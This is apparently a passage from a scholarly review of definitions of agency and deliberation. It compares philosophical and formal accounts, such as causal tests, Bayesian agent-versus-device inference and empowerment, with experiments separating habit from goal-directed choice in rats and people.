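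His main worry is about processes inside a person. When a thirsty woman reaches for a cup, her brain may predict how different muscle commands would move her arm. She can't notice or reflect on these predictions. Her thirst gives her a reason to reach for the cup, but she doesn't seem to have a reason for bending her elbow at one angle rather than another. She would have such a reason if calculating with predicted outcomes were enough for acting for reasons.

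Dung therefore adds two conditions. First, the system must have beliefs. He borrows an account from Newen and Starzak, on which beliefs are structured states of information that the system can combine with one another and with different motivations, and can revise in light of new evidence. He allows that some current or near-future model-based systems might have beliefs in this sense. Second, the beliefs must be reasons for the system itself. Following a tradition associated with the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, he suggests that this may require the system to represent its reasons as reasons, reflect on them, and endorse or reject them.

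The chooser at the fork can't do this. It represents that going left leads to bad berries, but not that this fact is a reason to go right. Still, Dung proposes his two conditions as jointly sufficient for acting for reasons and leaves open whether both are necessary, so his account doesn't rule out that a simpler agent also acts for reasons.

Reflection probably isn't necessary. A small child might fetch a stool because it will let her reach the biscuits. It would be odd to deny that she has a reason just because she lacks the concept of one. Requiring reflection could also lead to a regress. If a fact can guide someone only after she judges that it is a reason, something has to make that judgement guide her. At some point, a consideration must be able to move an agent without a further judgement about it.

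*Agency and Normative Self-Governance* considers whether someone can respond to a consideration as a reason without representing it as one. It finds the idea promising but argues that it requires a reductive account of reasons, which explains what a reason is in other terms. Butlin's phrase "given their goals" suggests a simple account of this kind, on which a fact is a reason for an action if it helps to show that the action would serve the agent's goals. On this account, forward search is a direct way to respond to reasons. Someone who thinks a goal can't justify anything until the agent has endorsed it will disagree, and learning more about the program wouldn't settle the disagreement.

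The arm remains a problem even for those who accept the simple account. Butlin could say that the arm's control system only serves a goal set elsewhere in the person, whereas the search at the fork controls everything the program does. The search would then belong to the program in a way that the muscle calculations don't belong to the woman. But if engineers installed the same search as one part of a larger robot, running it would apparently no longer count as acting for reasons, even though the calculation was the same. Butlin may have to accept that whether a calculation counts as acting for reasons depends on its place in the whole system.

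### Is prediction the essence of agency?

Butlin treats forward search as a more advanced form of agency. In *Agency as a functional kind*, Davoody Beni (2026) treats something close to it as the essential property of all agents. A functional kind is a category whose members share a function, whatever they are made of. Davoody Beni argues that agents are united by their ability to make counterfactual models, which represent what would happen if they acted in various ways. He calls this property "super-explanatory", meaning that it explains many others, as the number of protons in a gold atom explains much about how gold behaves. His definition covers both living things and machines.

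Counterfactual modelling provides a single explanation for some important abilities, such as switching paths without trying them again and rejecting an action that one has never taken. But a robot could predict the outcome of every option, write the predictions to a log, and then act by reflex without using them to choose. The definition therefore needs to connect the model to the choice. The definition is also stricter than Butlin's theory of minimal agency, since it excludes standard Q-learning programs, which have no such models.

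Friston and Constant (2026) also include a world model in what they regard as a minimal definition of an agent. They require an agent's actions to rest on beliefs and desires, follow coherently from a world model, and be traceable to the agent's internal states. They illustrate this with a T-maze, a standard laboratory version of the fork. Butlin counts model-free learners as minimal agents, so the two definitions set different thresholds for "minimal", and which threshold is right can't be settled by pointing to model-free systems.

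"Modelling" can also mean something much weaker than prediction. Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, define an agent as an information-processing system that models its environment and uses the model in later interactions. They say that their view, like Briegel's, treats agency as "action based on internal modelling". But at the lowest level, any sorting of incoming information counts as a model. They say even a single electron could in principle be an agent if it sorted its interactions by position and spin. Higher levels add internal feedback, then the use of stored history, and finally counterfactual scenarios.

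Barzegar and colleagues acknowledge that it is counterintuitive to call an electron an agent. They answer the objection that their definition is too weak by pointing out that it leaves room for more demanding kinds of agency at higher levels. This is reasonable if they want a notion that physicists can apply widely, but only the counterfactual level has much to do with deliberation. Sorting temperatures into warm and cold, as a thermostat does, involves no alternatives.

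Their definition also makes agency depend on how observers describe a system. An atom can be an agent when physicists treat it as a collection of particles, but not when they treat it as a single unit. This conflicts with genuine agency, which is supposed to belong to the system itself. The model-based chooser has less of this problem, because whether it stores the berries separately from their value is a fact about how it works.

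Work on human prospection, the ability to imagine and evaluate possible futures, suggests that people have something in common with such a chooser. Sripada cites a 2017 article by the philosopher Peter Railton. Its title places the affective system, the part of the mind that produces feelings, at the core of the capacity to act for a reason, along with "evaluative model-based learning and control". In such a mind, imagining the berries would arouse disgust, which would count against going left. Dennett's rudimentary creature also relies on feelings, but it attaches them to the action itself, so they can be out of date, as a stored value can.

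Sripada holds that complex reinforcement learners can deliberate, plan and make choices. He thinks it is plausible that people are such learners, though this is still an open empirical question. In his slides, he argues that such agents can't truly be morally responsible because their basic aims come from outside them. If he is right, even a very good deliberator could lack a kind of agency that many people care about.

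Being good at choosing the means to a goal may also not be enough for a less demanding kind of agency. Shea, in *Representation and Agency* (2026), argues that an agent needs some unity among its goals, so that it doesn't undo by one action what it was trying to achieve by another. His example is a person at a buffet who wants both food and the respect of friends, and has to weigh the two in a fairly stable way. Forward search doesn't guarantee such unity. If the delivery robot's priorities changed every minute, it could search perfectly each time and still spend the morning going back and forth between room 12 and the charging socket. Shea thinks this danger grows as a system's methods for pursuing goals become more complex, and that designers will have to give the system ways to keep its goals coherent, either by building them in or through training.

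## Defining an agent by how its behaviour would change

Applying the definitions discussed so far requires knowing what happens inside a system, such as whether it stores plans or predicts outcomes. An engineer can check this in a program she wrote, but it is much harder to check in a trained network with millions of weights, or in an animal. Some researchers therefore define an agent by how it behaves, or by how it would behave in other circumstances, and leave open what produces the behaviour. These are definitions of agency rather than deliberation, so a system might satisfy them without considering any alternatives.

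### A mouse on ice

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that blocks a pipe may be exactly the right size to stop the water, but only by accident, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

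In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and goes left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose an experimenter puts the cheese on the right only one time in ten. The two chances swap, so a mouse that wants cheese should go left. They also swap if she leaves the cheese alone and changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times in four. If she makes both changes, they cancel out and the mouse should go right again. A mouse whose choices follow this pattern is an agent under the definition, and a mouse that goes right whatever she does is not.

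The experimenter has to change the rules of the situation, which Kenton and colleagues call its mechanisms. She would learn nothing by moving the cheese once, after the mouse has set off, because the mouse couldn't know about the move. She has to make the same change in every trial, give the mouse time to learn, and then see whether the way it chooses has changed.

Further interventions show what the mouse wants. If cheese starts to appear regardless of where the mouse ends up, and the mouse then stops adapting to the ice, its position mattered to it only as a way of getting cheese. The experimenter can also make the mouse's choice have no effect. An agent would then have no reason to adapt its choice to the cheese's location, but a mouse that turns towards the smell of cheese by reflex would still do so.

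Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals under certain assumptions. One is that agents always respond to a change in the best possible way, but real mice don't always do this. Another is that no two agents share a goal. When a robot helps a person get what she wants, the procedure wrongly identifies the two as one agent.

### Does the maker count?

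Suppose somebody alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, even though this now makes the room colder, so the thermostat fails the test. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat by itself isn't an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is.

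Kenton and colleagues say much the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. For example, if engineers freeze the weights of DQN, the program that learned to play Atari games, and then swap the effects of "left" and "right", DQN will keep moving the wrong way. If they train it again with the swapped controls, it will learn to use them. On their definition, the training process therefore counts as an agent, but the frozen network generally does not. Butlin counts the frozen network as an agent because training explains its moves. He and Kenton and colleagues can agree about everything the network does and still disagree about whether the process that produced it makes it an agent.

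Including the creation process can also make the test for agency too easy to pass. A doorstop together with its maker passes, since the maker would have made it thicker for a wider gap, but the maker does all the adapting. The same is true of the thermostat. DQN is different because the training procedure can find the new moves without new ideas from the engineers. So it matters which part of the larger system adapts.

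Some simple programs pass the test by themselves. The lever program soon changes its choice when somebody swaps the levers, so it is an agent under this definition, although Butlin excludes it. Räz's improved wired program, which repeats a rewarded response and otherwise switches, also passes, though Räz dismissed it as a database.

The route planner with a factory-installed map is harder to classify. It will choose a new route if an engineer corrects its map, but not if the roads change and nobody updates the map. Kenton and colleagues require that the mouse be aware of a change, and editing the map seems a fair way to make the planner aware. However, someone could also make a thermostat work with the altered heater by swapping two wires. We can't explain why editing the map informs the planner but swapping the wires rebuilds the thermostat without knowing what the map does inside the planner.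 The test can avoid this problem by allowing only changes that the system can discover through its own inputs, but then the planner fails.

### The intentional stance as a calculation

Dennett had proposed a different way to recognise agents from the outside. He distinguished three strategies for predicting what something will do, which he called stances. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and the thing's physical makeup, and the design stance uses what the thing is designed to do. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent, works out what it should believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. A chess player can predict a computer's move this way by looking for its best move, without knowing anything about electronics. Dennett held that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts has beliefs and desires.

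Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice of stance into a calculation. They call a system a device when an observer describes it by a rule that leads directly from inputs to outputs, and an agent when the observer describes it by a goal it pursues. The observer starts by giving the two descriptions equal probability, watches what the system does, and applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence:

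P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

In an invented example, a robot comes to four junctions that look different from one another and turns left, right, right and left, which is the shortest way to room 12. If the robot is a device, it has a list that gives one turn for each kind of junction. There are 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 possible lists and only one produces these turns, so their probability is 1/16, or 0.0625.

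Suppose that, if the robot is an agent, it is equally likely to be heading for any of four rooms and takes the best turn nine times in ten. Room 12 then contributes ¼ × 0.9<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.164 to the probability of the observed turns. If each of the other three rooms would have required the opposite turn at two junctions, together they contribute ¾ × 0.9<sup>2</sup> × 0.1<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.006.

A second robot drives twice round a block whose four corners look alike, and always turns right. Half of the possible lists give a right turn at such a corner, so the probability that a device would behave this way is 0.5, however many laps it does. An agent heading for any of the rooms should have turned left at one corner, so it would have made one mistake on each lap. The probability that an agent would behave this way is therefore (0.9<sup>3</sup> × 0.1)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.005.

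| Illustrative numbers | Robot going to room 12 | Robot circling the block |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the turns if it is a device | 0.0625 | 0.5 |
| Probability of the turns if it is an agent | 0.170 | 0.005 |
| Probability that it is an agent | 73% | 1% |

Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle moving around a grid containing four balloons. Under the device description, each move depended only on what was in front of the triangle and its previous move, which allows about 10<sup>14</sup> different rules. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description was more than 200 million times as probable as the agent description. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent description was over 900 times as probable. The method still favoured the agent description when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36, because the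 balloon was hard to get to. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, the method gave a 92% probability that it was a device, although neither description predicted its moves well.

On this approach, a thermostat is a borderline case because the mechanical description "start heating when it is too cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the set temperature". The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is a much clearer case of an agent. AlphaGo normally combines this network with a search through future moves, but the network can play at a high level without the search. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts the moves well.

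This frozen network is therefore an agent for Orseau and colleagues, though it would fail the test in *Discovering Agents*. If the rules changed so that the player with less territory won, the network would still try to get more. An observer who had seen only ordinary games could not have known this. After watching some games under the new rules, she could conclude that the network's goal had always been territory. The statistical method finds the goal that best explains what a system has done, but several goals may explain the same behaviour equally well until the system faces a situation in which they would lead to different actions.

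Kenton and colleagues object that a system that makes only one yes-or-no choice already has such a short description that ascribing a goal to it can't shorten it. They also object that, because the method considers only what a system actually does, it may count the rock in the pipe as an agent.

The contrast between agents and devices also has a technical problem, since a planner is itself a program that turns inputs into outputs. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that if an observer considers every possible program and prefers shorter ones, describing an agent as a device adds at most a fixed length to the description. They suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. Whether a system counts as an agent then depends partly on which descriptions the observer considers and how she weighs them, and they accept that the resulting probability is subjective.

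### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this kind of relativity is unavoidable. They take four conditions for agency from work by Barandiaran and others: a system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to that goal. They argue that checking any of these conditions requires first making a choice that isn't determined by the system itself. They call a set of such choices a reference frame.

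They illustrate the boundary with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. When a person uses a stick, an observer may count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Similarly, one could count all of a neural network as the agent, or only its last few layers. Whether something is the source of its actions depends on which variables the observer includes. Kenton and colleagues say their own test also depends on this choice. If their model leaves out what an agent really wants but includes the things that lead to it, those things will appear to be its goals.

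Goals are even less constrained. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can be described as wanting 20°, and a rock as wanting to convince everyone that it is a rock. A goal that gives every outcome zero value is consistent with any behaviour, because no action is better than another. Abel and colleagues conclude that observers need some further principle to pick out the meaningful goals. One candidate is Dennett's principle that attributing goals to a system should help predict or explain what it does.

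Adaptation is similarly ambiguous. A fixed policy is adaptive in the sense that it gives different outputs for different inputs, but not in the sense that its response to the same input can change.

These examples are good evidence that "is it an agent?" is often an incomplete question, but they don't show that the answer is up to the observer. A car's speed depends on what it is measured against, but its speed relative to the road is a fact. Similarly, once someone has fixed the boundary, the variables and the changes that count, whether the mouse adapts is a fact. Some choices are also better than others. People who think that organisms actively maintain their own boundaries would deny that these boundaries are arbitrary, and an observer who attributes a secret wish to the rock learns nothing by doing so. Abel and colleagues call the choices arbitrary, but they say their argument is philosophical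 and not a formal proof.

### Measuring control in bits

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, quantify agency. The paper, whose authors include Friston and Constant, uses the terms intentionality, rationality and explainability for the three conditions in their minimal definition of an agent. The predictive version of projective simulation is based on active inference.

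The number, called empowerment, measures how much a system's next action can affect what it observes next. When each action leads to a different observation, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions. In the paper's T-maze, a simulated animal can go left, go right or visit a cue. One arm contains cheese and the other an electric shock, and the animal can't leave an arm once it has entered. The cue shows where the cheese is.

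At the start, left and right both offer an even chance of cheese or shock, so they count as one option for the animal. Visiting the cue is a second option, so the animal's empowerment is log<sub>2</sub> 2 = 1 bit. If it enters an arm, it will observe the same thing whatever it does next, so its empowerment falls to log<sub>2</sub> 1 = 0 bits. If it visits the cue first, all three actions have different predictable results, and its empowerment rises to log<sub>2</sub> 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. Wilson and colleagues describe 0, 1 and 1.585 bits as low, intermediate and high agency.

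The calculation captures the important point that information can give a system more control. But the same animal gets all three scores within two moves, so the scores describe its situation more than what kind of thing it is. A program that chose at random would have the same options in the same maze. Wilson and colleagues measure what the animal could do if it chose freely. They point out that an animal that always wanted cheese would score 0 if the measure included preferences, because it would always take the same route.

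The result also depends on how the researcher classifies observations. In a standard software version of the maze, the animal observes its position as well as the cheese or shock, so every action has a distinct result and empowerment is at its maximum from the start. This is an example of the dependence on frames that Abel and colleagues describe.

The proposal defines an agent partly by its internal states. Wilson and colleagues calculate empowerment from what the animal believes its actions will do, and their explainability condition requires an observer to inspect its beliefs and preferences. They hold that a program of this type always chooses rationally given its model, so they attribute strange behaviour to mistaken beliefs or unusual preferences. That makes it very hard for such a program to fail the test of rationality.

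### Four ways to build a definition

These disagreements are partly about method. In *Introducing a four-fold way to conceptualize artificial agency*, the philosopher van Lier (2023) describes four strategies for working out what artificial agency is. She takes the first three from Matti Sarkia.

- *Gricean modelling*, named after the philosopher Paul Grice, starts with a very simple creature and adds only the abilities it needs to cope with harder conditions. Van Lier sketches four levels of scientist, from one that stumbles around learning regularities to one that contributes to its field. She places the program from *How a Minimal Learning Agent can Infer the Existence of Unobserved Variables* on the second level, because it learns to predict the results of its experiments.
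- *Analogical modelling* compares an AI system with something more familiar, such as a human scientist or a corporation.
- *Theoretical modelling* looks for general regularities that hold for all agents, whatever they are made of. One example, from Christian List and Philip Pettit, is that an agent represents how things are, has states that specify how things should be, and acts when the two don't match.
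- *Conceptual modelling* studies how researchers use the word "agent". It separates the fixed core of their definitions from the parts that vary, and then tests the result against a large collection of papers.

Van Lier recommends using all four together. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) propose modelling agents as systems whose history, adaptable abilities and surroundings always influence their actions and goals.

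The causal and statistical definitions are examples of theoretical modelling. They apply equally to mice, firms and programs because they don't mention any mechanism, but this omission is also their main weakness. List and Pettit's regularity applies just as widely, and a thermostat arguably satisfies it. Gricean modelling, by contrast, requires the researcher to ask which abilities produce the behaviour.

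### The planner and the table

Suppose engineers run the delivery robot's planner on every sequence of inputs it could receive during a shift, record the action it chooses in each case, and put the table into a second robot. At each step, the second robot looks up the full sequence of inputs it has received that shift and carries out the action listed. When it finds the east door locked, it goes to the west door, as the first robot does, but it doesn't compare the west door with the lift. The philosopher Ned Block made this kind of machine famous in 1981, when he used one that held conversations to argue that intelligent behaviour isn't enough for intelligence.

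The two robots behave identically, so the method of Orseau and colleagues gives them the same probability of being agents. If a goal best explains the first robot's route, it also best explains the second's, even though the second robot literally contains a rule that maps inputs to outputs. Dennett's intentional stance works equally well on both.

The table also passes the causal test. Suppose the east door now leads to a staircase that the robots can't use. Both robots discover this and avoid the door for the rest of the shift, because the table has entries for mornings on which that happened. A smaller table, with one action for each current situation, would keep sending the robot to the east door. The large table passes without the robot considering anything, because it covers whole histories.

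Kenton and colleagues could reply that the robot's policy doesn't really adapt because the table never changes, but the lever program's halving rule never changes either. The robot and the lever program both adapt if adapting means responding differently after different experiences, and neither does if it means changing the most basic rule that links experience to action. Abel and colleagues say an observer has to make this choice. Neither option distinguishes the planner from the table, since the planner's basic procedure is fixed too.

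The definition by Wilson and colleagues does separate them, but only because it relies on inspecting a system's internals, and the table contains no beliefs or preferences for an observer to find.

Flexible behaviour is better evidence that a system has captured some regularity in its task than that it compares possible actions. A defender of outside definitions can reasonably object that no such table could exist, because, like Russell and Norvig's table for chess, it would need far too many entries. Any real system that copes with so many situations must produce its responses in some more compact way, so its behaviour is evidence about what happens inside it. But a compact system can still respond well without comparing possible actions. AlphaGo's policy network, for example, chooses good moves without searching ahead.

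For many purposes this doesn't matter. Experimenters can run the causal test on a mouse or a sealed program without agreeing on what a plan looks like inside it, and they can compare very different systems on the same scale. Someone who only wants to predict which way the robots will go has no reason to treat them differently. But although both robots took the west door, only one considered the lift first, and no one could tell which from a complete record of their movements.

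## Telling deliberation from habit in animals and people

Psychologists can't inspect a rat or a person the way an engineer can inspect the delivery robot's program, so they set up situations where an animal that predicts outcomes would behave differently from one that acts out of habit. They define a habit as behaviour that a situation triggers and that continues even when its outcome is no longer wanted.

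### Making the food unwanted

The spoiled berries at the fork were an imaginary version of a real test, which Adams and Dickinson developed with rats. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe the usual procedure:

1. *Training.* A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. *Devaluation.* Back in its home cage, the rat gets as many pellets as it wants, or it eats pellets and then feels sick because the experimenters have given it lithium chloride.
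3. *Test.* The rat returns to the lever. The experimenters count how often it presses, but no pellets arrive.

The rat should press less only if it knows that pressing produces pellets and decides whether to press based on how much it wants them now. After moderate training, rats do press less for a food they no longer want, but after long training they keep pressing. Dickinson and his colleagues concluded that practice had turned a goal-directed action into a habit, triggered directly by the lever and its surroundings.

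The last step must be done without food because a rat that received the unwanted pellets could learn from them, which would weaken even a habit. In *Stimulus control of habits*, one group of rats became sick after eating sucrose pellets and soon ate far fewer of them, while a comparison group received only harmless salt. When no pellets followed, both groups pressed about equally often, so the pressing looked habitual. When pressing produced pellets again, the rats that had been sick pressed less than the others. An experimenter who ran only the second test might have concluded that these rats were acting with foresight.

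A rat can also fail a devaluation test because it still wants the food. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that weak devaluation can lead researchers to mistake goal-directed actions for habits. Experimenters therefore usually check separately that the animal eats less of the food or that the person reports wanting it less.

### Habits are hard to produce in people

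If practice turns actions into habits in rats, it should do so in people too. In 2018, de Wit and colleagues knew of only one experiment that had shown this in people. Tricomi and colleagues had trained 31 people to press keys for snacks, some for one day and some for three, and then let them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. The people trained for three days were less likely to stop pressing for that snack than those trained for one.

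De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce such an effect, and the last two attempts were close copies of the original experiment.

| What people worked for | People | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Avoiding a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Coins in a game | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
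| Snacks, New York | 64 | 1,897 presses on average | 8,642 presses on average |
| Snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | 2,105 presses on average | 11,407 presses on average |

In the first experiment, a signal on the left of a screen warned of a shock to the left wrist, which participants could prevent by pressing a pedal. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Participants' responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74%, while their responses to the other signal fell by 2%. Longer training did not significantly change this gap.

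The snack experiments had similar results. In New York, people with one day of training pressed 0.24 fewer times per second for the snack they had just filled up on and 0.42 more times per second for the other, a gap of 0.66. With three days of training the gap was 0.84, so if anything the extra practice made people more sensitive to what they wanted. In Amsterdam the corresponding gaps were 1.41 and 1.39.

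These results don't show that people have no habits. Participants in all five experiments still made some responses for things they no longer wanted. Three days may also be too short to form a habit, since one diary study found that it takes 66 days on average. De Wit and colleagues mention a field experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there, but not in a meeting room. The cinema seems to have triggered a habit, though not one the experimenters had created.

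Another possibility is that the participants did form habits but overrode them. Tricomi and colleagues tested people inside a noisy brain scanner, which may have made overriding a habit harder. They also told participants only on the first day that they could stop pressing if they no longer wanted a snack, whereas de Wit and colleagues repeated this every day. The test measures only the balance between habit and deliberation, so someone who keeps pressing may have a strong habit or may be bad at acting on what she wants, and we can't tell which from the number of presses.

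In a second standard test, psychologists reverse the relation between pressing and reward, so that pressing prevents the reward. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* that this test didn't detect the effect of long training either. So the devaluation test can provide good evidence that an action depends on its outcome, but it has not reliably measured habit in people.

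### Common and rare transitions

A devaluation test usually gives an experimenter one informative observation per animal. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced what is now called the two-step task, which is meant to separate model-based from model-free control and provides evidence on almost every trial.

Each trial starts with a choice between two symbols. For example, symbol A might lead to a green screen 70% of the time and a blue screen otherwise, while symbol B does the reverse. The 70% transitions are called common and the others rare. On either screen, the participant then chooses between two options, each with some chance of paying money. These chances drift slowly during the experiment, so participants benefit from continuing to learn.

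The informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose a participant picks A, lands on the blue screen and wins. A model-free learner raises the value of A, because choosing A ended in a win. A model-based learner raises the value of the blue screen, which B is more likely to reach. If both screens were worth 0.5 before and the blue one is now worth 0.75, the model-based values are:

A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

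B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

So the model-free learner tends to repeat A, and the model-based learner tends to switch to B. The same reasoning gives a prediction for each kind of trial:

| Last trial | Model-free learner tends to | Model-based learner tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare transition, win | Repeat | Switch |
| Common transition, no win | Switch | Switch |
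| Rare transition, no win | Switch | Repeat |

Daw and colleagues gave this task to 17 people for 201 trials each. As a group, participants were more likely to repeat a first choice after a win, as model-free learning predicts, but the effect of winning also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, as model-based learning predicts. When the researchers fitted a mixture of the two to each person's choices, the median weight was 61% for model-free values and 39% for model-based ones.

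They also scanned the participants' brains. Researchers had linked activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, to model-free learning, so this activity should not have depended on the structure of the task. But it reflected both model-free and model-based values, in proportions that matched each person's choices. Daw and colleagues took this as evidence against a separate model-free learner in the brain. The finding also gives reason to doubt that two patterns of choice must come from two separate mechanisms.

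### Simple strategies that look like planning

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, ran artificial agents through the task and found that planning earns almost no extra reward in the original version. The best model-free program won on 55.8% of trials and the best model-based program on 55.7%, compared with 50% for random choices. An animal therefore has little reason to plan, though people may plan anyway because the experimenter has explained the task to them.

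Akam and colleagues therefore simulated a version in which choices made more difference to reward. Common transitions occurred 80% of the time, and each screen had only one option. One screen gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swapped at intervals. Model-based control was now rewarded on 64.9% of trials and model-free control on 59.4%. But the changes also made it easier for a program to look model-based without planning.

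Even an ordinary model-free program, which ignored the transitions, produced the model-based pattern. When its stored values for the two symbols were far apart, it usually chose the better one, which made a win more likely after a common transition and a loss more likely after a rare one. The program tended to repeat its choice after these results, but only because it had strongly preferred that symbol beforehand. The false signal disappeared when Akam and colleagues changed the statistical analysis to allow for a tendency to repeat correct choices. In *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) likewise found that relatively small changes to the task can make model-free programs look model-based.

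A second program learned fixed responses to what had just happened. After a win on the green screen or a loss on the blue one, it chose A. After a win on blue or a loss on green, it chose B. These four rules produce the same choices that the table predicts for a model-based learner, but the program follows them as a reflex taxi follows a rule about brake lights. Only the last trial affects the program's choices, while a model-based learner's choices also reflect earlier trials, so an experimenter can tell the two apart by checking whether earlier trials have an effect.

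A third program was harder to distinguish from the model-based one. It used each result to estimate which screen was currently giving more rewards, then followed a fixed rule for which symbol to choose in each case. It won about as often as the model-based program, and its choices looked very similar even over many trials. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart only by fitting a detailed model of each to the data, which works only if someone has already thought of the right alternative. Like the program that diagnosed a broken computer, this one forms a hypothesis about the present state of the world but doesn't predict where its choices lead.

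A change in the task can make such fixed rules fail. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version in which the common transitions occasionally become the rare ones. After a reversal, symbol A usually leads to the blue screen, so the rule "after a win on blue, choose B" picks the wrong symbol. A model-based learner only has to update its knowledge of where the symbols lead.

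### Wrong models that look like habit

People can also look less model-based than they are. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, Feher da Silva and Hare report that the results of one of their experiments fitted neither model-free nor model-based learning, and they concluded that the participants had misunderstood the task. When they replaced the abstract symbols and probabilities in the instructions with a story about causes and effects, the signs of model-free learning disappeared, to their surprise.

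*Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2020) argues that the usual mixture of habit and planning may come from people who plan with a wrong model. For example, a participant might believe that her choice of symbol affects her chance of winning on the next screen as well as which screen she reaches. She would then give symbol A some of the credit for a win on the blue screen and choose it again. Her choice would look habitual, although she had worked it out from her beliefs about the task.

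This is a strong objection to reading the 61% as the share of habit in human choice, but it is less certain that people are almost wholly model-based. In a later experiment, researchers gave 59 people the same improved instructions and still found a mixture of model-based and model-free learning, even after excluding participants who had answered questions about the task incorrectly. Signs of model-free learning were somewhat stronger when the options stayed in the same place on the screen, so that the same choice always required the same movement. One would expect this if some of the mixture is real habit.

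The two-step task and the devaluation test agree only in part. De Wit and colleagues cite studies in which people who looked more model-based in the two-step task adjusted better after devaluation, but how model-free they looked was unrelated to their devaluation results. Both tests therefore seem to detect something about goal-directed control, but it is much less clear what they show about habit.

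### Predictions made in advance

Even an animal that passes both tests may not have searched ahead when it chose. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* examines an alternative called the successor representation. A system that uses it stores, for each action, which later situations tend to follow and how often. To choose, it combines these stored predictions with the current value of each situation, without working through the steps in between.

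Suppose the left path at the fork leads to a passage, which leads to berries, while the right path still leads to bread worth 6. The system stores "left ends at berries". When it eats bad berries elsewhere, their value drops to −5, so it immediately prefers the bread and passes the devaluation test.

A different change shows whether an animal is using the shortcut. The experimenter places the animal directly in the passage, where it finds that the passage now leads to cheese worth 10. An animal that searches forward from the fork would predict the passage, then the cheese, and go left. One that relies on the stored prediction still expects berries and goes right until it has walked the whole route again. Two experiments found a difference of this kind in people, who adjusted more easily to changed rewards than to changed sequences of events.

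Studies of brain damage provide some evidence that rats have two processes. Rats with damage to one part of the striatum can't adjust after devaluation, while those with damage to a neighbouring part can still adjust even after long training. But stored predictions could explain the flexible process just as well as forward search. Evidence also suggests that some apparently model-based choices in people depend on connections they made earlier, while learning or resting, much as Dyna updates its values between moves. A person who chooses well after devaluation may therefore have deliberated before the test, at the moment of choice, or hardly at all.

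### Pausing at the junction

Researchers have studied the moment of choice by watching rats in mazes. A rat sometimes stops where the path divides and turns its head one way and then the other. Muenzinger and Tolman described this behaviour in the first half of the twentieth century, and psychologists call it vicarious trial and error. Tolman thought the rat was trying out the options in its mind.

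*The hippocampus and exploration* sets out the three phases that Tolman described in rats learning a task. At first the rat chooses more or less at random and doesn't pause. It then pauses often while its choices improve, and stops pausing once it has mastered the task. According to *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?*, animals also pause more when the options are close in value or the rewards have changed, and less when a simple rule such as "always turn left at this cue" is enough.

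Similar behaviour occurs in people. *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation* reports that people moving through a virtual environment paused longer and turned further when an offer was hard to accept or refuse. They did the same when they acted against their preferences, for example by skipping an offer they would normally value.

Hasz and Redish gave rats a version of the two-step task in a maze. Hasz and Redish (2018) state in *Corrigendum*, which corrects the abstract of their original paper, that the rats paused less at the first junction as they repeated a choice. Pausing at the second junction did not decrease, and it rose only after an unexpected transition. This fits the idea that rats pause when habit is not enough, but a surprised or uncertain animal might also hesitate without comparing options.

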